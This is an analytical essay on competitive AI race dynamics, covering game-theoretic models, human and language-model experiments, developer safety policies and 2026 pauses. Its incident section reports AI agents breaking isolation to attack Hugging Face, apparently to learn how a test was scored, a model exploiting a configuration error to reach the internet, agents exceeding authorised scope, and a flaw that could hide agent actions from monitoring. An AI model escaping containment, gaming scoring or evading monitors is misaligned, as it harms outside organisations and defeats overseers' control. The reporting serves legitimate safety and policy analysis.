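In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a leader at the threshold whose rival always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races again, it gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The slowdown provides a short period of safety, but the leader loses its lead. The leader does better by slowing down if the rival will also pace once it has caught up.

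The threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Each paces as long as the other always has, and after any breach both race forever. In the middle row, this works whenever both firms prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race. They need no regulator or treaty to enforce it, only a clear view of each other's behavior.

Firms' willingness to slow down also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. If they are above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause their profits do not grow and the danger continues. With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 0.06, two level firms prefer to pause rather than keep racing only if they are less than about five and a half months of full-speed work ahead of the threshold. At a hazard rate of 0.10, the limit is about 19 months. Firms that put off slowing down may therefore come to prefer racing.

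Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, the two boundaries would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.15 to 0.06, because firms would give up little growth by pacing. Patience also makes pacing easier if the hazard rate rises as the gap widens, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race.

The model leaves out some likely problems. It has only two firms, and they agree on where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to exceed it. In practice, a firm that estimated the hazard rate at 0.04 would want to race even if its rival estimated it at 0.06. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so neither firm has to fund it.

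### Progress that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a model in which a firm's internal progress becomes visible to rivals, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that abandons a joint slowdown can race unnoticed during that delay. Once its rival responds, both firms develop at full speed, so the rival can never close the gap.

Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard rate is below the lower boundary, and can survive any delay if the rate is above the upper boundary. Between the two, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. With *a* = 0.3 and the other numbers as before, the longest delay pacing can survive is about six months at a hazard rate of 0.055, one year at 0.06 and almost six years at 0.10. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely great enough to make restraint worthwhile.

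*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy it. An outside evaluator working inside the company could report this progress, and the paper gives the example of METR, which tests the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Earlier disclosure would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, since joint racing remains an equilibrium at every length of delay.

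### How far a race goes before it stops

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop. Stopping is permanent, and there is no safety threshold. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built without further risk.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the model implies an upper and a lower limit on how far the race can go. A firm that is level with its rival, and assumes the rival will stay where it is, gains by continuing as long as its profit would grow faster than the hazard rate. Once that is no longer true, the firm can stop safely, because its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. The race therefore never goes past this point. It also never ends before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

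One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how much the length of a race can vary. A firm's potential income grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as its technology advances. The firm captures half of that income if it is level with its rival, and 73 per cent if it is a year ahead. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. The race then ends after 1.9 to 3.5 years. In their equilibrium for firms with moderate rivalry, both firms continue to the upper limit of 3.5 years.

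If the two firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would choose to stop after one year, since neither gains on the other when both advance. The chance of disaster by then would be about 22 per cent, compared with 44 per cent after 1.9 years and 78 per cent after 3.5. When the firms can see each other perfectly but cannot commit to a date, they do stop, but later than both would like.

The upper limit depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, rivals' threats to do so could keep a race going past the limit. The same threats could also support an earlier stop, much as the threat of racing supports pacing in their other model.

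### Slow news and low trust

If a firm stops and its rival doesn't yet know, the firm falls behind, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. There are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

When firms can quickly detect what their rivals are doing, they eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each firm would prefer to stop second, so that it can advance a little further while its rival stands still. The race may therefore overshoot the upper limit, although under fairly general conditions the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

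Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that racing to develop it would lead to disaster in one year on average. For two evenly matched firms, stopping together immediately is worth ten times their current yearly profit, while racing until disaster is worth only about 1.2 times. If the firms trust each other to be rational, racing can persist only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, so even very slow detection need not prevent them from stopping.

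Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that each firm is either rational or a "crazy" type that never stops, and that neither knows its rival's type. The table shows the results for the same example if news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
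| 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Can stop at once, and become less likely to race forever as trust rises |

If each firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent. The levels of trust in the table are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of a joint stop is valuable. Firms need more trust to stop together when the technology is less dangerous. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, they would race in every equilibrium if the chance that the rival is rational were below about 38 per cent.

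Faster detection does not always help. Rational firms can end the race either by both stopping at an agreed moment or by one stopping first and waiting for the other to follow. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because the firm that stops first wants its rival to find out quickly.

Agreeing on a time to stop creates a different temptation for each firm to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If that proof takes years to arrive, waiting is dangerous and each firm may as well stop on time. But waiting is less dangerous when proof arrives sooner, so firms wait and the agreement fails.

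In the example, suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 per cent. The firms can then stop together at once if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, neither firm stops in any equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than seven months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if a pact relies on everyone stopping on the same day, while a large improvement would mean they no longer had to.

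In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing a rival's capability usually made the race more dangerous, which seems to suggest the opposite. Each team in that model sets its safety level only once, so a leader that learns of a close rival can only decide how much safety to give up and cannot reward the rival for holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms get information while they can still act on it, so one firm stopping can lead the other to stop, and one firm breaking that restraint can end it for both.

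The models differ in whether firms still have time to respond to what they observe, not simply in whether they observe capabilities or actions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms also observe capability, and can infer from it how fast a rival has been going. If labs disclosed their capabilities only just before an irreversible release, the effect might be closer to that in the older model.

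### One speed for every lab

Gan compares three competing labs with the same labs under a common rule on what share of its computing power each may put into making its systems more capable. The comparison covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so slower labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability. Each competing lab chooses its share once and cannot react to what the others do later. The common rule uses the share that is best for the three labs together.

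Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6 per cent. If every lab also had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance under the common rule would fall to 4.1 per cent.

The gap arises because a lab that slows down alone loses more, and reduces the hazard less, than if all three slowed down together. A month's delay costs a lab about 0.25 per cent of its expected earnings because the money arrives later. If the lab slows down alone, it loses roughly another 2.5 per cent because a rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize, and it removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. A racing lab therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would cut total hazard by about 3 × 2.75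 per cent, or 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 per cent is enough, because some lab wins the prize however fast they all go.

| How labs choose their speed | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
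| Labs choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan attributes the gap in danger between racing and the common rule to two forces, the contest for the prize and labs' failure to count all the hazard. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first, but only 39 per cent if Gan first makes labs count all the hazard. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to the prize.

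These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The number of labs, the 18 months and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe under government safety checks come from the AI Futures Project, as does the 75 per cent. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, that computing power doubles every six months and that the commercial prize makes up half of what is at stake for the labs. Gan then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value makes labs choose to race at that speed, so the model is not independent evidence that the contest is strong.

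Some conclusions change with these inputs. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing still takes 18 months, but the common rule lowers the chance only to about 4 per cent. The contest's average share of the gap also falls, from 65 to 44 per cent. If the full-speed chance is below about 12 per cent, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed racing speed. The results also require safety research to be effective when given extra time. If it achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down.

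The common rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06 per cent of computing power for 69 months. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, it could lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 per cent. The model leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better systems and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

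One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If one lab cuts to 5 per cent instead, the chance falls to 65 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if all three did the same. With a smaller prize, rivals would respond to one lab's slight restraint by speeding up.

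In this model, complete openness would slow the labs to the same pace as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speed would not help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, so no lab could treat part of the added danger as someone else's.

Gan treats this as an ideal case. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and labs that keep research private bring the contest back. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published findings. It covers the danger of losing control over AI, but not the risk that someone would misuse the findings. An outside check that reveals how capable a system is, without revealing how to build it, would avoid some of these problems but would not remove the reward for arriving first.

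Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement by six companies to carry out safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so labs in the model gain as much as before from going faster, and the race does not slow down. Audits can still make labs safer, but when every racing lab spends 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent when there is also a common rule.

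This finding depends on labs choosing their speed only once, so they cannot respond to an audit that shows a rival holding back. Gan also notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, an evaluator that reveals a firm's internal progress can make pacing possible. Audits may therefore do more to slow a race if rivals learn the results. However, Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and it is not obvious that the same threats would keep three or more cooperating.

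### When the rival goes ahead anyway

A more pessimistic model begins at the moment of deployment. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that can each deploy AGI first. Let *V* be the value of the AGI, *S* the share of it that goes to the state that comes second, and *I* the cost of deploying. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it is not, each state suffers a loss *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are

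- for the state that leads: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the state that follows: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Each state therefore prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But leading has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *D*. When *V* is between these two values, states deploy first even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

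Suppose *S* is 0, *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and *D* is 100. A state prefers to lead if the AGI is worth more than 20, but leading has a positive expected value only if the AGI is worth more than 120. If it is worth 60, the expected value is −30 for leading and −50 for following. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the first threshold would still be 20 and the second would rise to 1,020. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region between the two thresholds without deterring any state from racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a similar trap for firms that race because a rival's catastrophe would hit them too.

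Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so it expects to suffer the damage of war only if it strikes. The more destructive the war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. With AGI, waiting does not protect a state if the other state deploys an unsafe system.

The trap gets worse if a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, leading gains it an extra 0.1 × *D*. In the example that is 10, which cancels the whole cost of deploying, so the state would want to lead however little the AGI was worth. This gain grows with *D*, so the more the state feared a disaster, the more eager it would be to lead.

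Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to be first. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the second state gets about 45 per cent of the value, though it would need almost half if *D* were 1,000. Tan finds that a large enough private liability for unsafe deployment could also eliminate the region.

The disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes the other state will deploy. If both could hold back, each would get 0 in the example instead of −30 or −50, and the size of the disaster would be a reason to do so. Tan acknowledges that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race starts, whereas in a race already under way, each side can expect the other to accelerate.

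That reply seems too strong, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models are also already racing and can still stop. Tan's account fits best when a rival is about to deploy and cannot see or respond to restraint in time. Tan also compares leading and following at one moment, with one value of *π*. Extra time for safety research would raise *π*, but a state has no reason to wait for this if its rival will use the time to deploy.

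Even so, a larger danger can fail to deter firms that watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh describe a variation of the model in *Racing to Ruin* in which the danger created by advanced technology persists after development stops. Stopping then spares a firm only the added danger from further progress. If the existing danger is already severe, the firm has less future profit to protect, so it races for longer. This doesn't happen in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because safety eventually catches up during a pause and the danger disappears.

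Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of extinction, and treats this as consistent with the suicide region. The acceleration is equally consistent with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms race if they think the hazard is below the lower boundary, or if it is in the middle range and each expects the other to race. The models differ more clearly on what developers do as they become convinced that the danger is greater. In Tan's model, they deploy as early as before, or earlier if they distrust their rivals' safety work. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough hazard makes slowing down worthwhile, even for a leader whose rival does not slow down.

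## Evidence on how competitors treat safety

Theoretical models can show when a developer would gain by cutting back on safety, but not whether people or companies do so. Few researchers have tested this under controlled conditions. Most of the evidence comes from what developers have published and done, which is harder to interpret because a company can have several reasons for the same decision.

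### A race between paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited volunteers online, paired them and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead then won 100 units, or the two shared them if they had tied.

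At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had acted unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, someone who had acted unsafely half the time faced a 30 per cent chance. Losers kept what they had earned, however unsafely they had played.

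Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected that people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis, and players acted unsafely about as often at 90 per cent as at 60.

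The rules may partly explain this. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 units each. If one makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 102 units in the 60 per cent group and 97 in the 90 per cent group. So the higher maximum greatly lowers the expected payoff from constant unsafe play but hardly changes the payoff from getting slightly ahead of a careful rival.

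Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after players deviated from their original model's predictions. This group seems to have acted unsafely more often than the other two. One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the signs of the reported tests and the other results support this reading. The comparison is weaker evidence than the planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing the first results.

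Fernández Domingos and Han's other findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is a link between a person's choice and the rival's previous move. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had acted unsafely as after it had acted safely. The link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

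The evidence on falling behind is more fragile. Players who were behind were more likely to act unsafely, but the result is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for each player's first move (p = 0.048 with the control, 0.113 without). It also holds only for players whose own last move was safe. After an unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to act unsafely again. The data therefore do not fully support the claim in the paper's title.

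Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The higher immediate pay might have tempted someone playing alone too. The stakes were also small, with a £2 prize and a bonus capped at £5 for the whole session. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt rivals and outsiders. The experiment does not show whether shared harm would make people more careful or lead them to give up on caution because they expected a rival to take the risk anyway.

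### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The models differed far more from one another than the human groups did.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
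| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

People and models can behave differently even when their averages are similar. Individual people covered almost the whole range from cautious to reckless, while most of the models stayed within a narrow part of it. The rival's last move was the best predictor of unsafe choices by people and by Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players was a stronger predictor for GPT-5-nano, as was the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

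Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely in 20 per cent of its decisions when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last, as the fear of falling behind would suggest. But when one sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, and the model acted unsafely in 63 per cent of its decisions when leading and 50 per cent when last.

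It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not report this test for the models in the table, some of which are much more capable. In a further trial with the small model, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story around the game then affected the model's choices when P stood for safe but not when Q did, although the game was the same.

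These results provide little evidence about how an AI company would behave or how safe the models are in ordinary use. But they are a reason to distrust any simulated AI race in which language models play the executives, unless the researchers have checked that the models can follow the game and make similar choices when the wording changes.

### Role-playing the race

The role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising includes negotiation, secrecy and governments, which a game with two choices leaves out. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet or Baidu. Over several turns, they invest in research, bargain and take secret actions as they try to build a transformative AI system. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* collects what the exercise's three lead facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

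When teams made all their research public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Most teams deceived others at some point. One company signed a treaty that barred further advances until safety research was complete, then continued in secret. Several teams often reached the goal on the last turn. Each then rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe, and a single unsafe system meant a bad ending for everyone.

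Games went better when governments coordinated, or when players paused before building the most advanced systems and used the time to check safety. In almost every game, at least one team became an advocate for safety, though the facilitators say this may reflect a player's own views or an attempt to gain influence. Having an advocate did not guarantee a good ending. Companies mostly cooperated when governments made them, and agreements that teams made in the last minutes often broke down.

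The exercise cannot show how likely any of this is in reality. Its designers set it up so that companies race ahead unless governments act first, so the races are partly a result of the rules. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to prepare players for surprises. The three facilitators designed and ran the game, supplied the observations and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they are similar in age, gender and academic background. Players came mostly from the United States and Europe and were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders.

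Intelligence Rising is more useful for finding ways cooperation might fail. One example is a company signing a treaty and then ignoring it. This requires only secrecy and a large prize, not unusual malice, and pacing fails under the same conditions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### What developers wrote into their policies

Developers have acknowledged in writing that rivals can influence their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

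The clause shows that a rival's conduct can lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but not why. OpenAI might want to protect its market share, or it might think that strict safeguards achieve little once anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The second reason is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal can switch to the rival's system. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second poorly guarded system adds a danger of its own.

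Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. One weakness of this condition as a way to slow a race is that a rival close behind cannot get Anthropic to slow down by slowing down itself, because the condition depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, not on what the rival does.

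Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, describes a later commitment, from June 2026, in which Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger dismissed this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be right, but a company in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down if all the others do, would make the same promise sincerely.

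Departing staff have provided some evidence from inside the companies. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor. In September 2026, NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up money makes it more credible that Coxon believed the warning. But neither statement includes an example of a company dropping a safety measure because of a rival, and Leike's complaint could also describe a company that favored products for reasons other than competition.

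### The pauses of 2026

Two developers slowed down on their own in 2026, which shows that competition does not always come first. The first pauses followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found a week later that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would be scored.

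OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down: this incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, OpenAI had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources to safety. Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

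In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. At the end of August, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters reported that in the same period OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,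 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause in training weakened its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI chose to be careful even though, like a lab in a stag hunt, it was unsure what its rivals would do.

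But the pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. Each was short. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest run. The pauses also followed incidents that had already affected outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has reasons to stop that are largely unrelated to a distant catastrophe, including lawsuits, regulators and the theft of its own secrets. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. The pauses therefore fit the view that developers take care when failures are visible and someone can hold them responsible. They provide less evidence of how developers would treat a danger that was not yet visible.

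A pause at one company also did not show how secure it had become. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

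### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay, announced in November, is a better test because the company says that no incident prompted it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (making a system behave as people intend). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

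Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. The company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes Anthropic changed its schedule, because it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and it accepted some of that slowdown.

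How much it accepted is less clear. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, during the delay. WPXI also reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even a complete six-week halt would lose only about as much progress as the company made in 12 weeks a year earlier.

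Not all competitors followed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This shows that a company that slows down cannot count on others to do the same. It does not prove that Google neglected safety, since Google may have tested the models carefully before releasing them.

### Calls for a common pace

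Many people at frontier AI companies say that competition makes it hard to slow down. By the end of July 2026, 1,171 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement released that month. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. The statement says companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

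The request would create the option of a slowdown without calling for one immediately. This makes it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign, but a signature is therefore little evidence of when someone would want to use the option. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In a stag hunt, that could give labs some of the assurance they need. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but OpenAI's pauses in the following weeks show that this is too strong, at least for short stops after an incident.

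In September, Amodei proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal whatever others did. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had itself delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

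*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered the second part of Amodei's essay, on legislation, on 30 November. Amodei is most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, but exempts safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

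Hours later, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, a company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a limit. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. It left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

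OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. This is a serious gap, because an agreement to pace development requires each company to know where its rivals stand.

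Critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that large labs can afford many lawyers and that such rules would let them "close the club behind them". He also asks who would control the officials with power over AI. Tech Trenches points out that the second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay appeared, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

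A developer that fears a catastrophe and one that fears new competitors would both ask for common rules, so the motive cannot be inferred from the request alone. The details of a rule are better evidence. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a large one, which supports Le Pogam's suspicion. A waiting period delays all frontier developers equally and does not delay companies that only build products on existing models, but it could still help the leaders keep their lead. A developer can also have both motives, and a rule that benefits its sponsor may still reduce the danger.

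### What keeps medicines and aircraft safe

Companies can compete without neglecting safety, as the drug industry shows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), drawing on Askell and colleagues, describes what keeps drug companies careful. A company cannot sell a drug until a regulator has approved it, so cutting tests short delays the product. Patients can sue, and a scandal damages the company's other products. Doctors prefer medicines with a good record, and insurers add pressure too. Together, these pressures raise the minimum level of safety for every competitor, so no company loses its place in the market by meeting it.

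The history of drug regulation is less encouraging. In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, the US Congress first required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Competition had not led to this rule before the disaster, which was one the country could recover from. The rules also do not prevent every harm. Grey and Segerie cite the opioid painkiller OxyContin, whose makers, they write, knew of the risk of addiction but continued to market it aggressively.

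Aviation works similarly. An authority certifies each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and airlines lose business if passengers fear flying with them. Crashes are also sudden, visible and usually traceable to a cause, so a company cannot easily leave outsiders to bear the losses.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after these controls had weakened. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had been under great pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and that the regulator had left too much of the certification to Boeing's employees. An approval process therefore protects people from competitive pressure only if the approver can judge the product independently. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft, which limited the harm and gave other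 manufacturers a strong reason to avoid the same mistake.

AI development lacks most of these conditions. Grey and Segerie note that few AI products need approval, liability rules are underdeveloped, and customers struggle to judge how safe a system is. Drug regulators can rely on clinical trials, and aviation authorities on decades of engineering tests. AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure what a model can do.

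Approval before sale would also come too late to address dangers that arise during training and testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. Clinical trial rules are the closer parallel, because they require a company to get permission before it gives an experimental drug to the first volunteer.

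## How competition acts on regulation

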